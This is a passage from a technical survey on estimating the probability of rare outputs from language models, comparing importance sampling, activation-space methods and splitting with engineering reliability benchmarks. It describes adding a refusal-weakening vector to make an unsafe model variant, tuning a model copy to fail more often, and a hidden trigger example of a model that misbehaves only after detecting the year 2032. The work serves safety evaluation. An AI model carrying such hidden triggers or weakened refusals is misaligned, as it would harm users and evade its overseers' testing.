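- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) is exponential tilting, applied to each position separately. It uses gradients to estimate how much each token would raise the target's logit on average, and makes the helpful tokens more common. It can't represent interactions, such as a target that wins only when the last two input tokens are the same.
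- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) tilts the whole input at once, by a factor of exp(Mₜ(x)/T), where T is a tuning constant. It samples from this distribution with a Markov chain that replaces one token at a time. It uses half as many samples again as the nominal budget, because it discards the first third.

The other two extrapolate from activations, the numbers that the model computes internally:

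- Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) takes 65,536 activation vectors from just before the output layer and rescales them so that their components are uncorrelated. It splits each vector into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder, then combines every part with every remainder. This gives 4.3 billion artificial vectors, and the estimate is the share that produce the target token.
- Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) treats the margin g as normally distributed and extrapolates from its mean and standard deviation.

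QLD is close to line sampling, a method that engineers already use, but it uses an empirical distribution instead of a normal one. Its chosen direction points to the design point, the shortest rescaled vector that produces the target. QLD splits each sampled vector into a part along this direction and a remainder. For each remainder, it finds the interval along that direction in which the model produces the target, and counts how many of the sampled parts fall inside. Line sampling relies on independent inputs, but QLD's two parts are only uncorrelated. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its accuracy improved but levelled off below that of the importance samplers, so the remaining error was bias.

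They still consider such methods promising, because an importance sampler has to find inputs that cause the failure. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that produces a given output, but it would be easy to estimate that output's probability by treating the hash as random.

### The 2024 results

The score is the Itakura–Saito loss, which is zero for a perfect estimate. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The table gives the average over the eight distributions. The first row is the best constant guess, which represents crude Monte Carlo.

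| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The importance samplers did best, but none of the methods was accurate. Wu and Hilton also scored the methods by squared error in the logarithm, which is easier to interpret. By that measure, MHIS was typically off by a factor of five on the 4-layer model, and the constant guess by a factor of 14. Which importance sampler did better depended on the distribution. On the same model, MHIS had a lower loss than ITGIS on the letter-and-word pattern (0.55 against 2.30) but a higher loss on Spanish (2.19 against 1.66).

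Wu and Hilton developed the methods on four distributions and finalized them before testing on the other four. Both importance samplers, ITGIS and MHIS, beat QLD on each half for all three models. The ranking of the two samplers was less stable. On the 2-layer model, MHIS did better on the development half (1.68 against 1.98), while ITGIS did better on the test half (1.41 against 1.63). The test half was not fully held out, because Wu and Hilton tuned the constant T for every distribution, using tokens more common than the targets.

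A more serious limitation is that these losses are for adjusted estimates, not the raw ones. The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which the importance samplers often return. Wu and Hilton therefore passed each method's estimates x through a curve, axᶜ + b, and chose a, b and c to minimise the loss against the reference probabilities. They fitted the curve for each token using only the other tokens. But someone testing a new model has no reference probabilities, so they cannot fit such a curve.

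### Splitting among activations

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, make that objection and score the raw estimates instead. They also add a fifth estimator, which applies multilevel splitting to activations. Researchers had used splitting on image classifiers in 2019. Text can't change by small amounts as images can, but activations can, so the copies that splitting makes can move gradually towards failure.

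The method, GA-AMLS, works like subset simulation. It ranks 2,000 activation vectors by −g, the margin by which the target token leads. At each level, it keeps the top 40%, copies them, and moves each copy through 900 steps of a Markov chain. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁵ takes about 13 levels, and estimating one of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23.

The chain needs a formula for the density of the activations, and nobody has one, so Parulekar and Liu use a product of Student's t distributions with five degrees of freedom, applied to rescaled activations. The method estimates the target's probability under this fitted distribution, which may differ from its probability under the real inputs. Some of the vectors the chain visits may not correspond to any text.

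It is also slow. Each target requires between 23 and 41 million evaluations of the final layer, although all targets share the 65,536 full model calls. Parulekar and Liu found that it took 300 to 400 times as long as QLD and three to seven times as long as the importance samplers, a difference that does not show up when the budget is counted in model calls.

### How the cost of underestimates changes the ranking

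Parulekar and Liu's loss function stays finite at zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates. At one setting, it penalizes an estimate that is too low by a given factor as much as one that is too high by that factor. At another, it is almost the same as the Itakura–Saito loss.

| Model | Cost of underestimates | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | Activation splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | Equal | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
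| 2 layers | Equal | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 layers | Equal | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 layer | Higher | 312,000 | 83,800 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 layers | Higher | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,020 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | Higher | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,550 |

When overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, activation splitting is best, though only barely on the 2-layer model. When underestimates are penalized more, QLD is best on all three models. QLD usually overestimates, while activation splitting is closer to the true probability on most tokens but occasionally far too low. Under the second setting, the penalty is about 990 for an estimate a thousand times too low and 6 for one a thousand times too high, so a few bad underestimates determine the average.

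The importance samplers, which ranked first in 2024, rank last in every row. The main reason is probably their estimates of zero, which the fitted curve had replaced with a reasonable small number. Parulekar and Liu also corrected a numerical error in the public QLD code, so QLD's 2024 losses are slightly too high.

Scoring raw estimates is more realistic, but it treats a zero like any other bad estimate. An analyst who gets zero knows that the sampler found nothing and can try another method, while one who gets 10⁻¹¹ for a true probability of 10⁻⁸ has no such sign that something went wrong.

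### References with four expected hits

A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ should rank first about 4.3 times in 2³² inputs. By the usual rule for crude Monte Carlo, its reference value has a relative error of about 48%, compared with 15% at 10⁻⁸ and 5% at 10⁻⁷. Of the 5,926 targets, 22% have reference values based on fewer than 20 hits.

This noise is too small to explain the largest errors, which exceed a factor of a thousand, but it matters when two methods perform similarly. Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison with minimums of 20 and 50 hits per target. Under equal costs, activation splitting then no longer beat QLD everywhere. On the 2-layer model, combining their results for different ranges of hits gives average losses over all targets of 40 for splitting and 53 for QLD. For targets with at least 50 hits, the averages are 51 for splitting and 31 for QLD.

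The filter removes the rarest targets as well as the noisiest references, and the ranking changes mostly because the rarest targets are gone. QLD is better on the 2- and 4-layer models for targets with more than 2,000 hits, where the references are very accurate. Activation splitting is better on all three models for targets with 50 to 200 hits, where the reference error is at most 14%. Its advantage on rare tokens is therefore real, but its average score depends on how many rare tokens the test includes.

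### A thousandfold error from the wrong tail

The hexadecimal distribution was the hardest for activation splitting. Parulekar and Liu took 12 of its target tokens on the 2-layer model and varied the assumed distribution of activations, with one run per token:

| Assumed distribution of activations | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|
| Normal | 92% |
| Student's t, 10 degrees of freedom | 50% |
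| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom (the default) | 8% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | About 0% |

Student's t distribution has heavier tails when it has fewer degrees of freedom. A standard normal variable exceeds 6 with a probability of about 10⁻⁹, but a t variable with five degrees of freedom does so with a probability of about 10⁻³. If rare outputs come from extreme activations, the estimate therefore depends largely on the assumed tail. The assumed tail made much less difference on the two other distributions tested, Python code and English.

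The experiment used only 12 tokens, so the gap between 8% and 0% is a single token and can't show that three degrees of freedom are better than five. The gap between 92% and 8% is 11 tokens against one, which is hard to attribute to chance.

The usual checks would not have revealed these errors. The Markov chains accepted moves at the intended rate and stopped depending on their starting points within tens of steps. Parulekar and Liu also ran the default version five times on each of 264 targets. Repeated estimates for the same token typically varied by a quarter or less, while the errors varied across tokens by factors ranging from five to more than a thousand.

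### Tests on full generated text

In practice, people worry about whole responses rather than single tokens. Models usually sample each token according to its probability, so the same input can produce different responses. Three studies have tested estimators in this setting, each using a different substitute for the true probability.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely the worst of many queries is to produce a harmful output. They measure the probability for each of 100 to 1,000 queries, transform the ten highest values so that they should lie on a straight line, and extend the line to predict the highest probability among as many as 90,000 queries. They compare the prediction with the highest probability among the same number of held-out queries.

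In most of the tests, the harmful output is one fixed sentence. A model assigns a probability to every token, so multiplying these gives the sentence's exact probability without sampling, but the result does not count other wordings of the same information. Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by at least three orders of magnitude on average.

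In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues counted responses that contained a key term. They sampled 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries, or 500 where harmful responses were very rare. The highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. If every query had a true probability of 1%, the highest of 10,000 estimates, each based on 100 responses, would be 6 or 7%. The estimates used to make the forecast have the same kind of noise, so the forecast and the reference value could agree even if both were too high.

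In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a small model that writes children's stories produces 100-token continuations of one prompt that are unusually hard to read, unusually probable or unusually improbable. Their Markov chain cuts a story at a random point, uses the model to write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result with a bias toward extreme values. They combine chains with different strengths of bias and reweight the results to recover the original distribution.

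For comparison, Dorman and colleagues drew about four million stories directly, using roughly the same number of tokens. With that many stories, an estimate of a probability of 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ has a relative error of about 10%, and a story with probability 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ is expected to appear about once. The Markov chains estimate probabilities several orders of magnitude lower, where there is no independent reference. There, Dorman and colleagues rely on confidence intervals and on comparing the full chains with their first halves. Some tail estimates changed by nearly their own size, so the researchers conclude only that the order of magnitude is probably right. Neither check would detect a kind of story that none of the chains had found.

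Some of the least readable stories the chains found repeat one syllable dozens of times. The model gives these stories a fairly high probability although no human would write them, a kind of failure that is easy to overlook.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, test larger models, with 1 to about 14 billion parameters. For each of 313 harmful requests, they estimate the probability of a harmful response, as judged by a second model. Their importance sampler draws from an unsafe version of the model, made by adding to its activations a vector that weakens refusals. The likelihood ratio is a product of one factor per token, so it could vary enormously in a long response. To limit this, the sampler can mix the two versions' token probabilities, or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens, which makes every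 later factor 1.

Angell and colleagues compare importance sampling with a reference estimate from 10,000 ordinary responses per request. They report that importance sampling matches the reference with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and can estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴ from 500. But at 10⁻⁴, 10,000 responses include only one harmful response on average, so the reference has a relative error of about 100%, as crude Monte Carlo does on RP201. On Olmo-3-7B, one of the models tested, 82% of requests produced no harmful response in 10,000 attempts, and for those requests the reference can't distinguish an estimate of 10⁻⁵ from one of 10⁻⁷. The comparison is convincing for probabilities of about 1% and above, where the reference's relative error is 10% or less. For rarer responses, it can reveal a bias shared by many requests but can't confirm any single estimate. It also can't detect the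 judge's mistakes, because the same judge scores both sets of responses.

The newest work draws more directly on rare-event simulation. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) cites Au and Beck's paper on subset simulation, and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) cites a 1995 survey of rare events in queueing and reliability models. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) apply the idea behind splitting to text as the model generates it. At intervals, their method moves samples from unpromising beginnings to those that seem more likely to lead to the rare output. It samples only from the original model, so it doesn't need an unsafe version of that model. They report better efficiency and reliability than crude Monte Carlo on safety-related tasks. Like splitting on two queues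 in series, the method depends on recognising which partial histories can still lead to failure. A response that begins with a refusal and turns harmful later could look unpromising until almost the end.

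## How do language model problems differ from the engineering benchmarks?

A language model differs from a bridge in two ways: it is a neural network, and its inputs are text. Image classifiers, which are neural networks that sort pictures into classes, share only the first difference. Multilevel splitting carried over to them almost unchanged, so text is probably the greater difficulty. (In this section too, the worked figures and the comparisons with engineering methods are the author's own unless a source is named.)

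### Splitting on image classifiers

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) estimates how often a network picks a different class for an image when every pixel is changed by a random amount between −ε and ε. The pixel values are continuous, the input distribution is uniform, and the limit-state function is the original class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. A structural engineer would see this as an ordinary problem with many inputs, 784 for small grey images of digits and 3,072 for small colour photographs.

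At each level, the method kept the best tenth of 10,000 samples, copied them, and varied the copies with a random walk. Its estimates closely matched crude Monte Carlo wherever failures were common enough to count, although the colour photographs needed a longer walk. The two methods also agreed on a network with about two million parameters, but the crude Monte Carlo runs for that network had only five million draws, so they can't check probabilities much below 10⁻⁵.

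A smaller test used a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. The reference answers came from formal verification, which proves whether any input at all can violate a stated property. It had already settled 500 properties of this network, 172 of which can be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172 and gave exactly zero for the other 328, while crude Monte Carlo with 10¹⁰ draws missed eight of the 172. No problem in TNO's repository has a failure probability of zero. Splitting would run forever on a problem with zero probability, so Webb and colleagues stop when the estimate falls below a chosen minimum.

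*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) reports that researchers had also used splitting to estimate how often autonomous driving policies fail.

Webb and colleagues caution that if an adversary chooses the input, the distance to the nearest failing input (the design point) may matter more than the failure probability. This matters even more for language models than for structures such as bridges under wind load, because some users deliberately search for inputs that make a model fail. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ under random text offers no protection against someone who has found a failing input and keeps sending it.

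### Tokens allow no small moves

Tokens can't be changed by a small amount, the way a pixel can be made 1% brighter. They can only be replaced by other tokens. This is a problem for splitting, which depends on small changes because a copy close to its original usually still satisfies the current level. Wu and Hilton's samplers partly get around this by computing gradients as if tokens could change continuously, then using them to estimate which replacements might help. These gradients only approximate the effect of replacing one token with another.

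The loss of the design point is more serious. Suppose the input is 32 random hexadecimal digits, so there are 16³², or 3.4 × 10³⁸, equally likely inputs. If the model ranks a target token first with probability 10⁻⁹, it does so for 3.4 × 10²⁹ of them, and each one contributes a negligible share of the failure probability. A single point in a structural problem has no probability either, but the points around the design point also fail, and together they often account for much of the failure probability. Failing texts may not be grouped in this way.

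Suppose a model fails when the second half of an input of 16 random hexadecimal digits repeats the first half. The failure probability is 16⁻⁸, or 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. There are 4.3 billion separate failing inputs, any two of which differ in at least two digits, compared with four failure regions in the four-branch function. A sampler that chooses each digit independently can't favor repetition in general. If it concentrates on one repeated string, nearly every draw fails and has a weight of about 16⁻¹⁶. The estimate is then 4.3 billion times too low and has almost no sample variance.

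Discrete inputs rule out FORM and weaken simple importance samplers, but splitting can still work if the model's score improves gradually. For example, if the score rises with the number of matching digits, the copies can gain one match at a time.

### Activations have a simple boundary and an unknown distribution

The margin between the target's logit and the highest other logit provides such a score, and activations are continuous. Each logit is a weighted sum of the activations just before the output layer, so the target token has the highest logit where 48,261 linear inequalities hold at once, one for each other token. The failure region is the intersection of that many half-spaces, whereas the oscillator's was a union. An intersection of half-spaces is always in one piece and has a single point nearest the origin, which QLD uses as its design point. The boundary is therefore simpler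 than most of those in TNO's repository, and the model's weights define it exactly.

In engineering benchmarks, the input distribution is known and the failure boundary is hard to find. With language model activations, the boundary is easy to find but the distribution is unknown, and a sample of 65,536 contains little information about combinations that occur once in a billion inputs.

Activation-space methods, including QLD, may sample activations that no real text would produce. Parulekar and Liu call this a fundamental limitation. Fitting their distribution to activations from real inputs keeps the samples closer to realistic activations but doesn't guarantee that a matching text exists.

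Their default distribution also treats the rescaled activations as independent. Under this distribution, the probability that two given activations both exceed 6 is about 8.5 × 10⁻⁷. If they share a heavy tail, it is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, some 60 times higher. When Parulekar and Liu tried a shared tail on 12 hexadecimal targets, the only estimate that had been at least a thousand times too low improved. The evidence is weak because it comes from one token, but the change is in the direction the calculation suggests.

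### Generated text does have a normal transformation

The usual transformation to independent standard normal variables works for text from a language model, even though nobody can write down how words depend on each other in text generally. Dorman and colleagues write that the probability of a completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. For each token, we can therefore lay the possible next tokens along the interval from 0 to 1, give each a length equal to its probability, draw a new standard normal U, and choose the token whose segment contains Φ(U). A 100-token story is then a function of 100 independent normal inputs. The same construction would work for the prompts if a second model wrote them, as Wu and Hilton suggest for more realistic tests.

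This transformation is exact but not very useful. The order of the tokens along the interval is arbitrary, so a tiny change in U can replace a word with an unrelated one and change the probabilities of all later tokens. FORM would have no slope to follow, and the distance from the origin would have no useful meaning. The lack of a simple transformation therefore matters less than it first appears, because having one doesn't make the geometry any easier.

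### A fixed network

A trained network has no obvious parameter that makes its failure rarer, whereas an engineer can make a rod stronger. Bounded relative error and logarithmic efficiency therefore apply to a network, as to the single steel rod, only once the tester defines a family of problems in which failure becomes rarer. Webb and colleagues do this by reducing ε, which makes misclassification rarer without changing the network. For a language model, the tester could count a failure only when the target token leads by a margin of at least τ, and then raise τ.

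Such a family may end abruptly, because a finite set of possible inputs has a largest possible margin, beyond which the failure probability is zero. A theorem about the limit as the probability approaches zero may therefore describe values that the network never reaches.

### One forward pass serves every token

A single run of the model gives a logit for each of the 48,262 tokens, so crude Monte Carlo can estimate all their probabilities from the same draws. An importance sampler that targets one token needs new draws for each token.

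Wu and Hilton's comparison makes crude Monte Carlo look worse than it would be in some applications, because a single run can be shared across all targets. The usual 256 targets per distribution take 16.8 million model calls. One shared crude Monte Carlo run of that size would produce about 168 failures for a token with probability 10⁻⁵, which gives a relative error of 8%. It would still be useless at 10⁻⁹. Running a separate sampler for every token in the vocabulary would take 3.2 billion calls, about three quarters as many as the reference run itself, so importance sampling makes sense for a few chosen targets. QLD and activation splitting avoid most of this computation because they reuse the same model calls for every target.

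Engineers also reuse runs, for example when one simulated earthquake gives the drift of every storey, so the difference is mainly one of scale.

### Open weights don't reveal the answer

Someone who knew one of TNO's formulas might be able to work out the failure probability from it. Nobody can work out a failure probability by inspecting the weights of a large network, so an estimator can use the weights without making the test pointless.

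*Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) combines importance sampling with abstract interpretation, a technique that follows whole sets of inputs through a program. The technique overestimates the set of inputs that violate a property, and importance sampling corrects for the excess. If the overestimated set contains every violation, a sampler that covers it can't overlook a failure region the way the sampler for the mechanical fuse did.

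Outer bounds are hard to compute for large networks. Webb and colleagues found that another method based on them ran out of memory on a fairly small image network when ε was 0.2. For a large language model, open weights currently help more with directing the search for failures than with proving that the search has found them all. Someone testing a commercial model without access to its weights can only submit inputs and observe outputs, as TNO's participants did.

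### Failure without an exact definition

The engineering benchmarks define failure with a formula, g ≤ 0, but no such formula defines a "harmful" output from a language model. The usual solution is to use another model to classify the output. For instance, Wu and Hilton suggest defining code as buggy if GPT-4, when asked to look for bugs, ends its answer with "YES".

Defining failure by the judge's verdict makes the event exact, but it may no longer be the event anyone cares about. Suppose one response in a million is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand. The measured failure rate is then about a thousand times too high, and a perfect estimator would reproduce it. Engineering has a milder version of this problem. The oscillator's 5σ threshold is also a stand-in for real damage, but an engineer can usually state the threshold and check how much the answer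 depends on it.

If the definition of failure changes, some methods can reuse their samples. Liu and colleagues prove that their weighted samples still give an unbiased estimate under a new definition, because all the text came from the original model. The estimate may still be noisy if few samples meet the new definition. An importance sampler built around the old definition may almost never produce the newly included failures.

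Many failures also have no intermediate values. For example, an agent has either deleted important data or it hasn't. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* considers an ideal score for such an event, which is the probability that a partly written output will end in failure. This score equals the average of the scores after each possible next token, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. The same kind of equation gave the exact answer for two queues in series, but the queues had 231 states, while GPT-2, a small language model, has about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs of ten tokens. Before the first token, the ideal score is the failure probability itself, so computing it would already solve the problem.

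The paper's method instead adjusts the weights of a copy of the model to make it fail more often, guided by a separate, differentiable signal, and then uses the copy for importance sampling. On GPT-2, 128 samples gave estimates within a factor of about 16 in 95% of repeated runs, on average over events rarer than 10⁻⁷. In the setting where its results were easiest to verify, the method was more than 800 times as efficient as crude Monte Carlo on such events, even counting the compute used to train the copy. A binary definition of failure therefore doesn't rule out importance sampling, provided that some other signal can guide sampling towards failure.

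### A function that gives no warning

Even that signal is missing in Wu and Hilton's example, where a model outputs a cryptographic hash (SHA-256). The hash is 256 bits that look random, and changing one character of the input changes about half of them.

Suppose that failure means the first 30 bits of a hash are all zero, which has a probability of about 2⁻³⁰, or 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Splitting on the number of leading zeros would save nothing over crude Monte Carlo. If we change one character of an input whose hash has 20 leading zeros, the new hash is no more likely to have 20 zeros than that of any other input, so the random walk at that level would accept only about one move in a million. Importance sampling wouldn't help either, because no pattern in the inputs makes failure more likely. Crude Monte Carlo needs about 10¹¹ draws for a 10% error, but we can calculate the probability directly by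 treating the bits as random.

That assumption can also be wrong without any visible sign. Suppose failure requires 100 leading zeros, and someone alters the function so that it never produces them. The failure probability is then zero, but the estimate under the random-bits assumption is still 2⁻¹⁰⁰. No feasible number of samples could reveal the change, so detecting it would require studying the function itself. The example therefore supports Wu and Hilton's interest in methods that use a model's internal workings, although it doesn't show that QLD or any other current method could tell the two functions apart.

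This difference is the most fundamental, because every engineering method faster than crude Monte Carlo depends on some structure in the failure event. It is unclear how often trained models behave like a hash, which has no such structure to exploit. But the importance samplers found failing inputs for many of Wu and Hilton's target tokens, so there was at least a usable signal for those tokens.

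### The closest engineering problems

For discrete inputs, the closest benchmarks are network unreliability problems, whose methods need no gradient. However, changing another token can undo a language model's failure, while breaking another link can never reconnect a network. The variant in which nodes fail is a better match because another node failure can undo a network failure, but most network methods can't easily handle it. The dodecahedron network also has a short list of likely failures, its two small cuts, and a language model may have no such list.

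Token-by-token generation resembles the first-passage problem because each token adds new randomness, as each time step of the oscillator's load does. Liu and colleagues redraw the rest of a response much as one version of subset simulation redraws the rest of the load. At chosen points, they sort the unfinished responses into bins, give each occupied bin about the same number of samples, and divide the bin's total probability equally among its samples.

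Liu and colleagues' estimate is unbiased however they choose the bins, but its variance depends on how much the chance of eventual failure differs within a bin. The same difference made splitting perform poorly in the two-point example from queueing. They therefore form the bins from the model's internal representations, citing evidence that these can be used to predict the safety of the final response even at an early stage.

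Long outputs cause the same trouble for importance sampling as many inputs did in the plane problem. If each token multiplies the second moment of the weights by 1.05, the second moment grows by a factor of about 130 over 100 tokens and 1.5 × 10²¹ over 1,000. A sampler for long responses therefore has to leave the model's probabilities nearly unchanged for most tokens.

The heavy-tailed sum is the benchmark closest to the problem of outlying activations. Methods that assume light tails do poorly on both, as activation splitting did when it used a normal distribution. But the terms in the benchmark sums are independent and have a stated distribution, so one term usually causes the failure. In a language model, several activations may become extreme together, and the tester has to infer their tail from a limited sample. So a method that is efficient for independent Pareto terms could still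 fail on activations.

Activation splitting produces underestimates that appear precise, as the fixed swap does on two queues in series. In Parulekar and Liu's repeated runs, random variation accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the logarithmic error. A large enough sample would correct the queue estimate, but activation splitting's error comes from using the wrong distribution and would remain even with unlimited samples.

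## Can a neural network be built whose rare-output probability is known exactly?

Yes, if a person sets the weights. Training produces weights that nobody can analyse exactly, so a trained network's failure probability still has to come from an estimate. The table runs from the least realistic construction to the most realistic. (The worked figures in this section are the author's own arithmetic unless a source is named.)

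| Network | What is exact | How like a trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear network or single neuron, normal inputs | The failure probability, Φ(−β) | Hardly at all |
| Small network that copies a test function | The failure probability | Only in its parts |
| Wide network with random weights | Nothing beyond the first hidden layer | Like a network before training |
| Transformer compiled from a program | The failure probability, for simple token rules | Same design, artificial weights |
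| Transformer trained to follow a rule | The rule's probability, but not the network's | Closest |

### Networks that copy a test function

A single artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the sum reaches a threshold t. If the inputs are independent standard normals, the sum is normal with mean zero and standard deviation |w|, the length of the weight vector. The neuron therefore fires with probability Φ(−t/|w|). This is the same problem as the plane with β = t/|w|. Adding more linear layers gives the same kind of problem, because their weight matrices multiply into one.

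A nonlinear network can have an exact answer too. The rectified linear unit, ReLU(z), returns z if it is positive and zero otherwise, and combinations of such units can reproduce any continuous limit-state function made of flat pieces. RP110, the function on which subset simulation often gives an answer a hundred times too low, needs only three, plus connections that carry the inputs past them:

g₁ = 0.85 − 0.1X₁ − 0.9 ReLU(X₁ − 3.5)

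g₂ = 2.3 − X₂ + 0.9 ReLU(X₂ − 2)

g = g₁ − ReLU(g₁ − g₂)

The last line returns the smaller of g₁ and g₂, so the network's failure probability is the known 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. A tester could add 998 irrelevant inputs and apply a random rotation to all 1,000. This would spread the two important inputs across the first layer's weights without changing the failure probability.

### Wide random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study multilayer perceptrons, which alternate weight matrices with a simple function such as ReLU. They draw the weights at random, as one does before training, and use standard normal inputs. Their method estimates the average output from the weights, without running the network.

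It tracks the cumulants of the numbers inside the network. The first cumulants are the means and the second are the variances and covariances. The third and higher cumulants are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure departures from it. The version that tracks only the first two works as follows:

1. Start with the input's mean vector, which is zero, and its covariance matrix, which is the identity.
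2. At a weight matrix W, replace the mean μ by Wμ and the covariance Σ by WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. At a ReLU layer, treat each incoming number as normal and integrate to find its new mean and variance. A standard normal number, for example, comes out with mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. The covariance of two such numbers shrinks to roughly a quarter.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the output.

The outputs of a ReLU layer are not normally distributed, but the next matrix adds up hundreds of them, and those sums are close to normal again. Higher-order versions track the remaining deviations from normality. Their mean squared error shrinks like 1/nᴷ, where n is the network's width and K is the highest order tracked. Wu and colleagues prove this for polynomial activations, and their experiments with ReLU are consistent with it.

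For networks 256 wide with two hidden layers, the best versions had about a thousandth of the mean squared error of sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers the advantage was a factor of 10 to 100, and with eight, the fourth-order versions did worse than sampling. When compared by running time instead, the current code often does worse than sampling.

For rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold, so the task was to estimate the probability that a number exceeds 3. Their third-order method used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. At probabilities around 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, which is 100 times smaller than 1 in 5,695, its relative error was under 30%, whereas crude Monte Carlo with that many samples would have an error of about 1,000%. The method beat every alternative tested until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller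 than 1 in 5,695. At lower probabilities, no method was much better than always estimating zero.

One of the alternatives fitted a normal distribution to sampled values, much like Wu and Hilton's GLD. Most of its error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants. Even a slight skew matters this far into the tail. A gamma variable with shape 1,600 has a skewness of only 0.05, but its probability of exceeding its mean by 4.75 standard deviations is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 10⁻⁶ for a normal variable.

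None of this gives an exact reference value. The method is exact only with one hidden layer, and for a threshold event that case reduces to the plane again. The error guarantee is an average over random weights as the width grows, so it doesn't bound the error for any one network. Wu and colleagues estimated their reference values from 2³⁴ samples, about 17 billion. An estimate from that many samples has a relative error of about 6% at the rarest probabilities where their method still helped.

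Random networks do offer an endless supply of new problems. A tester can draw fresh weights for every test, so nobody can look up the answer or tune a method to a particular network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the research group behind the paper, now runs a public contest on this basis with the competition platform AIcrowd. Unlike TNO's participants, the contestants see everything about the function. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the round that opened in June 2026 raised the depth from 8 layers to 32 and quadrupled the computing budget. The new budget is enough for about 65,000 runs of the network, almost the same as Wu and Hilton allowed per target token. However, contestants predict average neuron values, as AIcrowd's *Problem Setup* specifies, so the contest doesn't yet test rare events.

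Random networks are also too regular to stand in for trained ones. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that its method starts from a normal approximation and adds the lowest-order corrections, but that in a trained network a few specific higher-order departures from normality can matter much more. ARC adds in its contest announcement that good methods of this kind are hard to design even for tiny trained networks. An estimator that assumes normal tails would also look much better on wide random networks than it did on Parulekar and Liu's hexadecimal inputs, because language model activations contain large outliers.

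### A three-token trigger

Random networks also take continuous inputs, whereas many worrying failures depend on a specific feature of a text. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A simple network with this kind of trigger produces the target output if and only if three given tokens A, B and C appear consecutively in that order. Suppose the input has 30 tokens, drawn independently from a vocabulary of 100, each with probability 0.01.

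There are 28 places where the trigger could start, each with probability 10⁻⁶. Adding these gives 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, an upper bound because it counts inputs with two triggers twice. The exact answer comes from a small automaton, a machine that reads one token at a time and remembers only how much of the trigger it has just seen:

| Seen so far | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C | Any other token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
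| Nothing | A | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| A | A | A, B | Nothing | Nothing |
| A, B | A | Nothing | Trigger complete | Nothing |

Multiplying the probabilities through this table 30 times gives the answer. There is also a shortcut. Let sₙ be the probability that n tokens contain no trigger. For the first trigger to end at token n, the first n − 3 tokens must contain none and the next three must be A, B and C, so

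sₙ = sₙ₋₁ − 10⁻⁶ sₙ₋₃

with s₀ = s₁ = s₂ = 1. The failure probability is 1 − s₃₀ = 2.79997 × 10⁻⁵, only 0.001% below the bound.

The automaton matters more when a trigger can overlap itself. If the trigger is the same token three times in a row, the bound is still 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, but the exact probability is 2.77 × 10⁻⁵ because triggers come in clumps, like the oscillator's threshold crossings. The automaton also works when each token depends on the one before, if its state also records the last token. A tester can make the event rarer without extra work by lowering the token probabilities from 0.01 to 0.001, which gives 2.8 × 10⁻⁸.

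### Compiling the rule into a transformer

The remaining task is to build a transformer that follows the rule without exception. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. An operation on a single position becomes a small multilayer perceptron, and an operation that moves information between positions becomes an attention head.

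A program for the trigger could label every token as A, B, C or other. Two attention heads would then copy the labels from one and two places earlier, and a lookup table would mark each position where the three labels are A, B, C in that order. A final step would report whether any position is marked.

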